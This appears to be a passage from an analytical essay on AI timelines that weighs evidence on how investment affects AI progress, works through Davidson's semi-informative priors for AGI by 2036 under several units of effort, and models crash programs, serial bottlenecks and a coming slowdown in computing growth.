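OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 should be spread over the whole period since GPT-4, which makes it roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the old rate instead of seven times. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement,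 but doubts that it is.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters in early 2025 could see that companies were spending heavily on AI, but most still expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred.

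Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Their forecasts were still much more accurate than those of self-driving car makers. Todd had expected models to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models solved 94 percent by September.

At least one forecast was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they put the figure at about 75 percent.

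Most forecasters may have underestimated how much companies would spend, or how much the spending would achieve. Only the second mistake would mean that effort shortens the time to a goal more than people thought, and Todd's scores don't distinguish between the two mistakes.

### Old conjectures and new labor

Mathematics offers a second test that is in some ways cleaner. A proof needs no laboratory or clinical trial, and the supply of capable AI labor grew suddenly while the conjectures stayed the same, as they had for decades.

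Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, looked for changes in the pace of discovery up to August 2026. They found that AI had helped settle three problems from well-known lists that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when certain equations can be reversed. A mathematician and Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. The other two problems came from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, though AI settled only half of one of them. Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from that list. Cunningham and Rush called this weak evidence of acceleration because the numbers are small.

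The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many more problems. The pace of solutions to these rose more clearly in 2026, as AI got credit for a rapidly growing number of them, but Cunningham and Rush could date the solutions only roughly. AI systems working on open conjectures have to find the argument themselves, unlike the agent teams that formalized known proofs.

More attempts alone can't explain these results, because people could already run thousands of copies of earlier models, and those rarely solved a notable open problem. OpenAI dates its groundbreaking mathematics to a model that was better at predicting text. The models therefore had to become good enough first, and then companies could pay for as many attempts as they liked. This fits both the view that a surge can work only once enough is known and the view that more effort then shortens the time to the goal.

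The same AI labor had very different effects elsewhere. The software project cURL disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, and OpenSSL's count rose from 6 to 39 by early August. But Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent much more on finding security flaws, that AI may be better suited to some tasks, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

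Lists of solved conjectures also make it easy to overestimate a sponsor's chance of reaching one particular goal. Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 500 open problems. It would solve about ten, which would look revolutionary, but a sponsor who needs one particular proof would have a 98 percent chance of not getting it.

### More effort and better effort

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outsiders' estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If analysts have overestimated the compute used to train recent models, they have probably underestimated how much the algorithms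 improved.

The chips may still have been useful. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A company with few chips might have the same ideas but never learn which ones work.

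Larger training runs only require more resources, so a sponsor can order them. A better algorithm gets more out of each chip, but it arrives only if the research succeeds. Extra spending can also make progress look larger than it is. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the improvement on advanced tests was possible only with models that cost more to use, so part of the gain came from paying more for each answer.

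AI now makes AI researchers more productive. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. A count of researchers leaves out this gain. Because earlier spending helped produce the better models, the surge has also begun to supply some of its own research labor.

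### How much later AI would have come

Investors put more money into AI when they see it improving, which makes the effect of money look larger than it is. Suppose a discovery doubles the pace of research and investors respond by doubling their spending. Anyone comparing the years before and after would find twice the spending and twice the pace, an elasticity of 1, even if the extra money had achieved nothing. AlexNet came before most of the investment.

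Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the surge, but the estimates of efficiency allow a rough guess. If companies had only a thousandth of today's computing power for training, better methods would make up the difference in just under four years at a sixfold improvement per year, or in ten years at a twofold improvement.

The real delay would probably have been longer, because with so few chips researchers would have tested fewer ideas, and methods such as the Transformer would have helped less. Today's models would almost certainly not exist yet without the surge, but this does not show how much the last doubling of investment contributed.

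### A rough elasticity

With an elasticity of e, the pace of progress is proportional to (effort rate)^e. Comparing two periods therefore gives

e = ln(growth in pace) / ln(growth in effort)

Ho and colleagues found that the pace grew 1.95-fold at the break in 2024. Suppose the middles of the periods before and after the break are a year and a half apart. At 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in that time, which gives

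e = ln(1.95) / ln(6) ≈ 0.37

Doubling the effort would then save about 23 percent of the time. That is very close to what *GATE* assumes for AI software research, but the agreement is probably a coincidence, because other reasonable choices give completely different answers:

| Measure of effort | Measure of progress | Growth in effort | Growth in pace | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Ho's capability scale | 6-fold | 1.95-fold | 0.37 |
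| Researchers, at 11 percent more a year | Ho's capability scale | 1.17-fold | 1.95-fold | 4.3 |
| Computing capacity | OpenAI's pretraining loss | 11-fold | 7.1-fold | 0.82 |
| Computing capacity | Epoch AI's measure with no acceleration | Any | None | 0 |

In the third row, the midpoints of the two periods are about two years apart. An elasticity of 4.3 is far too large to be an effect of hiring, and shows only that something besides the number of researchers changed.

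The calculation also assumes that each point on the scale takes the same amount of work. If later points are harder to gain, effort had a larger effect than 0.37 suggests. But if the discovery of how to train reasoning models caused the whole acceleration, the extra computing power may have contributed nothing to it, and the elasticity could be zero even on Ho's scale.

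## Counting years, researcher-years or computing power in an AGI forecast

Estimates of the investment surge's effect differ too widely for anyone to calculate how much sooner AGI will arrive because of it. A forecaster can still choose a unit of effort, count how many units have passed without producing AGI, and estimate how likely the next one is to succeed. Davidson developed a method for this in 2021. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year since has learned only how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists yet.

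### Sixty-four failures

The method treats each unit of effort as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster starts with an estimate of that chance and lowers it after every failure. The chance on the next trial is

1 / (γ + n/α)

Here γ is one divided by the first-trial probability, the chance of success the forecaster gives to the first trial. The number of failures so far is n, and α is the weight of the starting estimate. The larger α is, the less each failure lowers the estimate. If the starting chance is 1 in 100, fifty failures lower it to 1 in 600 when α is 0.1, 1 in 150 when α is 1, and 1 in 105 when α is 10. Davidson considers the first change much too large and the last much too small, and mostly sets α to 1.

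Suppose a trial is a calendar year and the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, his central estimate. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1 in 364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × ... × 378/379 = 363/379

because almost everything cancels. That leaves a chance of 16/379, or 4.2 percent, that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. In general, when α is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(γ + n + m − 1).

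The 64 failures make little difference to this result. Without them, the chance of AGI in a 16-year period would be 5.1 percent. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, the failures lower the chance only from 1.6 to 1.5 percent. So people who think AGI is very unlikely by 2036 need a reason other than how long researchers have been failing, such as a belief that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

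The first-trial probability matters far more, and it is mostly a judgment. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events that have never happened sets γ at 2, which gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the ten-year figure rises to 99 percent. Davidson avoids this sensitivity to trial length by lowering the first-trial probability when trials are shorter. With monthly trials and a first-trial probability of 1 in 3,600, the chance of AGI by 2036 is still 4.2 percent.

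He chose 1 in 300 by looking at how long other ambitious goals took. Eleven major advances in science and technology took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures, so he assumed a 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to 1 in 300. Well-known mathematical conjectures have been solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He considers this evidence weak and would accept anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

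### Three ways to count researchers

Counting years gives 1957 the same weight as 2019, when 22,400 AI researchers published papers. To allow for the field's growth, Davidson considered three definitions of a trial based on researcher-years. The table compares the next ten years with the previous 70, for a field that began with one researcher and grows by 11 percent a year:

| One trial | Diminishing returns | Trials in the next ten years, as a share of all past trials |
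|---|---|---|
| Each researcher-year | None | 184 percent |
| Each 1 percent increase in the number of researchers within a calendar year | Within a year, but not from one year to the next | 31 percent |
| Each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years so far | Within a year and from one year to the next | 14 percent |

If a forecast counts each researcher-year as a trial, the thousandth researcher is as likely to produce AGI as the first. Davidson rejects this method because it concentrates the probability of AGI in a few particular decades, which is hard to defend when nobody knows how difficult the goal is. Also, if the field kept growing, a thousand years of failure would not make a forecaster any less optimistic about the next year.

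If trials are counted as percentage increases in the number of researchers within a year, a year with 2,000 researchers has only about 10 percent more trials than a year with 1,000. But the number of people who tried in earlier years doesn't change how much next year's researchers count. He finds the resulting forecasts plausible but can't connect this definition to economists' research equation in any simple way.

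He prefers to define a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then gives the same chance of AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000. If the field grows at a constant percentage rate, every year contains the same number of trials, as when the forecaster counts calendar years.

This definition follows from the research equation with λ set to 1:

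dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up from the beginning of the field gives

A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δR

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. The level of technology A is therefore proportional to R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, then m is 2, and 1 percent more research always improves the technology by 2.01 percent, whether R is a thousand or a million.

The derivation requires φ to be below 1. Davidson points out that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the 20th century while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. If φ were 1 or above, that rate should have risen.

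The derivation also assumes that each 1 percent improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI. If equal absolute improvements were equally likely to produce it instead, later research would count for much more. He chose percentages because he doesn't know how much research AGI will take, even to the nearest factor of ten. That choice is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the technology, but the equation doesn't require it.

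He also notes that the definition leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time, so ten thousand researcher-years count the same whether they take five years or fifty. This omission doesn't affect his results for steady growth, because a λ below 1 would slow AI research and a typical field by the same proportion.

### Why researcher-years double the estimate

The fields behind the 1-in-300 estimate were growing too, so only unusually fast growth should raise the forecast. Davidson takes 4.3 percent a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11 percent, based on the growth in published papers. Trials therefore arrive about 2.6 times as fast as in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 164 typical years, and the next 16 count as about 41:

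41 / (300 + 164 + 41 − 1) ≈ 8 percent

The forecast rises by less than 2.6 times because faster growth also means more failures in the past.

Both growth rates are uncertain. If typical fields grow by 8.6 percent a year, the estimate drops to about 5 percent. Published figures for AI's growth range from 3 to 21 percent a year, which gives estimates from 3 to 11 percent if typical fields grow by 4.3 percent.

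### Where the 15 percent for computing power comes from

For computing power, Davidson defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the amount used in the largest training run so far. To compare this with research, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as equal to about five doublings of computing power.

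A typical field takes about 16.5 years to double its total researcher-years, so each doubling of computing power counts as about 3.3 years. The count starts from the computing power that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 10^11, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training its language model GPT-3. Together, the lower price and higher spending amount to about 59 doublings, which count as roughly 190 years of failure to develop AGI.

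He expected computing to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, there will be 11 more doublings and the chance of AGI is about 7 percent. At $100 billion, there will be 21 more doublings and the chance is about 12 percent.

Two other estimates use biology to set the first-trial probability. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about 10^24 operations. The other assumes an even chance by the time a run matches all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. This second estimate also assumes no chance of AGI before a run reaches 10^21 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks.

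| Comparison | Tenfold increases needed for an even chance | Tenfold increases that had failed by 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | About 18 | About 18 | 12 percent |
| Evolution | 20 | 2.5 | 17 percent |

The estimate based on matching evolution gives a higher forecast than the one based on matching a lifetime, even though it requires 10^17 times as much computation, because its count starts so late that it includes little of the time in which researchers have failed to build AGI. A fourth estimate assigns equal probability to each tenfold increase in computation between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, and gives a forecast of 22 percent.

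Davidson averages the four estimates to get 15 percent. This is higher than the estimates using other units partly because of cheaper chips and higher spending, but a good deal of the difference comes from starting the count late. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 also raises the calendar-year forecast, from 9 to 12 percent with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100.

### The best case for each unit

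Calendar years require the fewest assumptions. Records of past inventions usually show how many years they took, and those years already include ordinary growth in staff and budgets. Someone who chose 1 in 300 while expecting AI to grow quickly would count that growth twice by switching to researcher-years. Years are also the natural unit if most of the remaining work can't be hurried.

Unlike calendar years, researcher-years reflect how many people work in a field. A field that grows from a handful of people to tens of thousands should have a better chance of success per year than one that stays small, unless extra researchers contribute almost nothing. Researcher-years also have the clearest connection to an economic model, although the number of AI researchers is hard to measure.

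The case for counting computing power is specific to AI, where larger training runs have produced better models. Computing power is also easier to define than research effort. But turning it into a forecast requires guesses about brains or about how much computing is equivalent to a year of research.

Davidson's central estimate starts with 30 percent weight on each of the three units (years, researcher-years and computing power) and 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the assumptions that made AGI by 2020 most likely. This gives an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent for other inputs he finds plausible.

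### Objections to treating research as repeated trials

Researchers build on earlier results, so their chance of success changes from year to year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet when each calendar year counts as a trial, the method gives the first year the highest chance of success. One forum commenter called the method useless because AI research had no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate.

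Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it hardly affects the answer. He tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25 percent. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. Requiring the achievements in sequence makes success in the early years even less likely, but after about 50 years the yearly chance is within a factor of two of that in the simple version.

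This simple method works only if the forecaster has no well-founded idea of how many achievements are still missing. Suppose someone knows that three independent ones remain, and that researchers have been working on each since 1956. Even under Laplace's rule, which gives relatively high estimates, each has only a 20 percent chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8 percent. An academic reviewer of the report argued that if AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, a forecaster would have to recalculate after each one, and that a war or a hostile government could also change the odds.

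Other critics object to how much of the method depends on judgment. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) criticizes mathematical papers that make readers search for key assumptions. The 4.3 percent growth rate is one such assumption, because few readers would guess that doubling it removes most of the difference between counting years and counting researcher-years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes the choice of comparable technologies and the upward adjustments for the other units as the most important parts of the method.

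Some forum readers wanted a more optimistic starting estimate, closer to Laplace's, partly because the Dartmouth researchers had been optimistic themselves. But this does little to raise the forecast if the forecaster allows that AGI might be impossible. With a 20 percent starting probability that AGI is impossible, a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 gives a 6.3 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while 1 in 10 gives only 5.9 percent. The chance falls because the failures should make someone who was more confident of early success suspect more strongly that AGI can't be built.

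The academic reviewer also disliked reducing so much uncertainty to one probability, because the right decision may depend on how far the plausible estimates differ. Suppose that, of five equally credible forecasts, four say AGI is far away and one says it is near. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and nothing if it is far, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. On average, preparing is worth 0.6, which is less than the 1 from not preparing. But not preparing could turn out 2 worse than preparing, whereas preparing could turn out only 1 worse than not preparing, so someone who wants to avoid the worst regret would prepare.

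### The same sums at the end of 2026

The 2021 figures covered 16 years, six of which have now passed without AGI. With 70 failures and ten years left until the end of 2036, the calendar-year estimate is

10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) ≈ 2.6 percent

Counted in researcher-years, the past 70 years equal about 179 typical years and the next ten equal about 26, which gives a 5 percent chance of AGI in those ten years. If the field grows by 9 percent a year, as AI publications did between 2013 and 2024, the chance is 4.5 percent. These estimates are lower than those from 2021 mainly because they cover a shorter period. The chance for the next year alone has barely changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

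The computing estimate needs new inputs because its $100 million case now looks too low. That case allowed for 11 doublings from GPT-3's training run by 2036. A run of 10^26 operations, about 300 times as large as GPT-3's, would use up eight of them. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that level, but outsiders don't know the size of the largest run well enough to replace the $100 million case with a precise figure.

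The method deliberately ignores what AI can already do. Davidson meant these numbers as a starting point that forecasters would adjust using such evidence, not as forecasts for today. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the estimates for the next few years, since AI systems were far from being able to run a company or conduct scientific research. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would cut his overall estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent.

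By late 2026, AI systems were settling open mathematical conjectures and doing part of the research on their successors. Someone who started from 2.6 or 5 percent should now raise that estimate, probably by a lot. The choice between years and researcher-years changes the starting point by a factor of two, and evidence about current systems could easily change the forecast by more.

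## How limits on compression change the count

Davidson could leave the parallel-returns exponent λ out of his forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy because he assumed the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. When effort suddenly jumps, as in a crash program, λ can matter a great deal.

### Steady growth and sudden growth

The pace of progress depends on L^λ, where L is the number of researchers, and effective research is the sum of L^λ over the years. If λ is 0.5, effective research grows by about 2.15 percent a year in a typical field and 5.5 percent in AI. Each rate is half the growth rate of that field's workforce, so λ cancels out of the ratio between them, and effective research still grows 2.6 times as fast in AI.

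Now suppose that a field has grown by 4.3 percent a year for a long time, suddenly becomes ten times larger, and then goes on growing at 4.3 percent. After t years, its effective research is

1 + 10^λ (e^(0.043λt) − 1)

times what it was at the jump. Without the jump, it would have grown by a factor of e^(0.043λ) each year. Dividing the natural logarithm of the expression by 0.043λ therefore gives the equivalent number of ordinary years of progress. For example, if λ is 1 and t is 10, the expression equals 6.37, its logarithm is 1.85, and the ten years are worth 43 ordinary ones.

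| Years since the jump | Ordinary years of progress, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 43 | 26 | 15 |
| 50 | 101 | 91 | 72 |
| 100 | 153 | 150 | 134 |

Suppose the field has failed to reach its goal for 70 years, and a forecaster uses Davidson's first-trial probability of 1 in 300. Without the jump, the chance of success in the next ten years is 2.6 percent. With the jump, a λ of 1 gives a chance of about 10 percent, a λ of 0.5 gives about 7 percent, and a λ of 0.2 gives about 4 percent.

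In the long run, the field gains the same amount of time whatever λ is. A workforce growing by 4.3 percent a year takes about 54 years to become ten times larger, so the jump puts the field's staffing 54 years ahead of schedule. Its knowledge eventually gets 54 years ahead too, because the research from before the jump becomes a negligible part of the total. λ affects only how soon the extra trials arrive. After ten years, the field has gained 33 of the 54 years if λ is 1, but only 5 if λ is 0.2.

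The field keeps that gain only if its workforce stays large, and crash programs are temporary. If the workforce returns to its old path after ten years and λ is 1, the field is 33 years ahead when the surge ends, but 40 years later it is only about 10 years ahead. The lead shrinks, even though no knowledge is lost, because ordinary research would have covered much of the same ground by then. A surge that ends before reaching its goal therefore loses most of its advantage over time.

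λ matters much less for gentle accelerations. In a footnote, Davidson considers a rise in the growth of AI researchers from 11 to 16 percent a year in 2020. He notes that total researcher-years would take a while to grow at the new rate. Without the acceleration, the 16 years to 2036 equal 41 typical years by the method above. With it, they would equal 52 if λ is 1, for a 10.1 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and 44 if λ is 0.2, for an 8.7 percent chance.

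The number of AI researchers seems to have grown fairly steadily so far, so ignoring λ has little effect on the researcher-year estimate. That would change if AI systems took over much of the research, because companies could then multiply their research workforce within months. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Davidson on another report, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that the computing power for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. If these minds were copies of one model and tended to have the same ideas, λ could be low, and much of the benefit would arrive late.

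### Steps that take a fixed time

Serial steps, which the research equation leaves out, can cap how much progress fits into a year. Suppose that each ordinary year of progress includes steps that take at least three months, such as a training run that researchers must finish before they can plan the next one. A calendar year can then contain at most four ordinary years of progress, whatever the budget. Adding such limits to the tenfold jump gives:

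| Minimum time for an ordinary year of progress | Progress in ten years, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 ordinary years | 26 | 15 |
| 3 months | 38 | 26 | 15 |
| 6 months | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 12 months | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A three-month minimum makes little difference, because without it progress would exceed four ordinary years per calendar year only if λ is high, and only in the first years after the jump. A six-month minimum more than halves the progress when λ is 1. With a twelve-month minimum, the extra researchers save no time, so the forecaster should count calendar years.

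At its present growth, AI makes about 2.6 typical years of progress per calendar year. If a typical year of progress took at least six months, AI could make no more than two per calendar year. Applying that limit to both past and future years would lower the researcher-year estimate for the end of 2036 from about 5 percent to 4.4 percent.

AI research has several steps of this kind. Large training runs take months. Shulman pointed out that the first chips of a new design also take a few months to make, and they don't improve the chips a company already has. Better software can improve all of a company's chips at once. He therefore expected software progress to speed up first, with the time it takes for efficiency to double falling from about eight months to four, then two, and eventually toward one. But efficiency can't double every month if each doubling requires a three-month training run,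 so his forecast works only if researchers can find and test most improvements much faster than that.

Learning from the real world could take longer still. In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd says one possible obstacle is that AI may need years of data from actual use before it can do many important jobs. AI systems can gather some of that experience in parallel. Ten thousand robots can collect ten years of practice in about nine hours, but finding out whether a ten-year investment paid off still takes ten years. Davidson, now at the research organization Forethought, argued in September 2026 that data bottlenecks would slow an explosion in AI capabilities but not prevent it.

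*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* takes a more pessimistic view. It argues that AGI by 2043 depends on training methods that avoid slow, step-by-step learning, and puts the chance of developing them at 40 percent. A commenter replied that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so an AI that learned at human speed could still be ready by 2043. That is a good reply for 2043 but not for 2036, because ten years of learning, starting now, would take all the remaining time.

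AI researchers would remove some of these delays but not others. Suppose one cycle of research takes eight months, five for thinking and programming and three for a training run. Researchers who think and program ten times as fast would cut the cycle to three and a half months, and infinitely fast ones would cut it to three. To go faster, they would have to learn more from short experiments. Shulman expected AI researchers to rely heavily on small networks and small problems because large experiments are so expensive. Small experiments would help only to the extent that their results carry over to large models, and often they don't.

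### Why the odds may be highest during the surge

Shulman argued that the present is "a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year" because computing power is growing unusually fast. It had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of those orders of magnitude came in the 58 years before 2010, and the rest came in the 13 years after.

He started from a rough guess about how much computing AGI needs. The amount a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute is almost certainly too little, and the amount needed to repeat evolution by brute force should be more than enough. He spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. In 2023 he expected the current expansion to cover about half of the remaining range within about ten years. Someone who accepts both assumptions should give AGI, if it ever arrives, about a 50% chance of arriving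 during the expansion.

In an article updated in October 2026, Todd argues that this pace can't last much beyond 2030. The computing power available for AI is growing about threefold a year, partly because AI chips have taken over factory capacity that used to make phone chips. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones, so they can double their share only once more. After that, TSMC needs new factories, which require machines that only ASML can make. Todd thinks world chip production might then grow by only 20 percent a year, and computing power by about 50 percent as chips become more efficient. AI companies may also start to run out of researchers in the early 2030s. He estimates that if growth in both computing power and the number of researchers slows sharply, progress that used to take two years could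 take five to seven.

With an even spread like Shulman's, slower growth in training computation could cut the yearly chance of AGI by more than half. Davidson's version gives each tenfold increase between 10^21 and 10^41 operations a 4 percent chance of being the one that produces AGI, and leaves 20 percent for larger amounts. If the largest training run has now reached about 10^26 operations, five of those increases have happened without producing AGI, which raises the chance for the next one to 5 percent. If computation triples every year, a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years, so the chance of AGI is about 2.4 percent a year. If it grows by 50 percent a year, a tenfold increase takes 5.7 years, and the chance drops to 0.9 percent a year.

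Todd expects the slowdown to be gradual. The research equation gives the same result, and a low λ makes the slowdown even more gradual. If growth in the number of AI researchers suddenly fell from 11 to 4.3 percent a year, the next ten years would still be worth 20 typical years if λ is 1 and 24 if λ is 0.2, compared with 26 if growth continued. A low λ therefore delays both the benefits of a surge and the slowdown after it ends.

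The limits may also ease. Todd notes that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years and could invest far more if AI earned trillions of dollars. But new chip factories and power plants take time to build, however much companies spend. AI systems that replace scarce researchers would probably help sooner, since companies could run them on chips they already own.

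The argument also assumes that computing power is the right thing to count. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed how often AI had gained a major new ability. Over the previous ten years, this had happened about once every three years, or once every three orders of magnitude of computing power. Both rates fit because computing power had grown by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, as Erdil points out in the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

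The two counts give very different forecasts once growth slows. Suppose AGI needs three more such abilities. If we count years, they will take nine years. If we count computing power, they need nine more orders of magnitude, which would take 19 years at threefold annual growth and 51 years at 50 percent. Counting computing power gives a later date here, but it gave Davidson a higher chance of AGI by 2036 because he compared AI with typical fields, which grow much more slowly. This calculation compares the coming years with the fastest decade in AI's history, and almost any future growth would be slower than that.

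### Putting weights on several units

A forecaster who doesn't know which unit is right can give each one a weight and update the weights as evidence comes in. To do this, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of what actually happened, as calculated with that unit, and then scales the weights to add up to 100 percent. If two units start with equal weights, and the chance of no AGI by now was 50 percent under one and 25 percent under the other, their weights become 67 and 33 percent.

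If the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance of success, the chance of n failures in a row is 299/(299 + n). By the end of 2026, n is 70 if trials are counted in calendar years and about 179 if they are counted in researcher-years. For computing power, n is about 217, assuming that the largest run is 10^26 operations and that each doubling still counts as roughly 3.2 typical years. The last column below assumes that computing power triples each year until the end of 2030 and grows by 50 percent a year after that. The starting weights are Davidson's.

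| Unit | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 | Updated weight (rounded) | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30 percent | 81 percent | 35 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Researcher-years | 30 percent | 63 percent | 27 percent | 5 percent |
| Computing power | 30 percent | 58 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| AGI is impossible | 10 percent | 100 percent | 14 percent | 0 |

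The weighted average is about 3.7 percent, compared with 4.1 percent using the starting weights. Davidson's low-end forecast starts with 50 percent on calendar years, 30 percent on researcher-years and nothing on computing power. His high-end forecast starts with 10, 40 and 40 percent on the same three. Those weights give 2.6 and 4.3 percent here. His own range was much wider, at 1 to 18 percent, mainly because he also changed the first-trial probability and the starting date.

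Crash programs in other fields are also evidence about which unit to use. Suppose that effort on the atomic bomb rose a thousandfold at the start of 1942. If λ is 1 and the other assumptions are the same as for the tenfold jump, the next three and a half years equaled about 118 ordinary years. Counting researcher-years would then have given a 28 percent chance of a bomb by mid-1945, compared with about 1 percent from counting calendar years. This case alone favors researcher-years by more than 20 to 1.

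But AI may not resemble the bomb. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the same unit suits both, and that otherwise the bomb has no bearing on AI. The evidence then favors researcher-years by only 2.7 to 1. If the chance is 10 percent, the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1. Even these ratios are probably too high, because people pick the bomb as an example knowing that it succeeded, and because its sponsors committed most of the money only after physicists had good reason to think it would work.

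The failure to cure cancer by 1976 hardly changes the weights, because counting researcher-years would have given a 97 percent chance of failure and counting calendar years 98 percent. The National Cancer Institute's budget grew only 2.4-fold after inflation. Even if all of that growth had come at once in 1971 and λ were 1, the five years to 1976 would have been worth only about 11 ordinary years.

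Cancer research is more useful as a warning about serial steps. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on a similar chain of discoveries should assume a longer minimum time for each year of progress, which brings the forecast closer to a count of calendar years. But most AI experiments produce results within months, so that minimum is probably much shorter than in cancer research.
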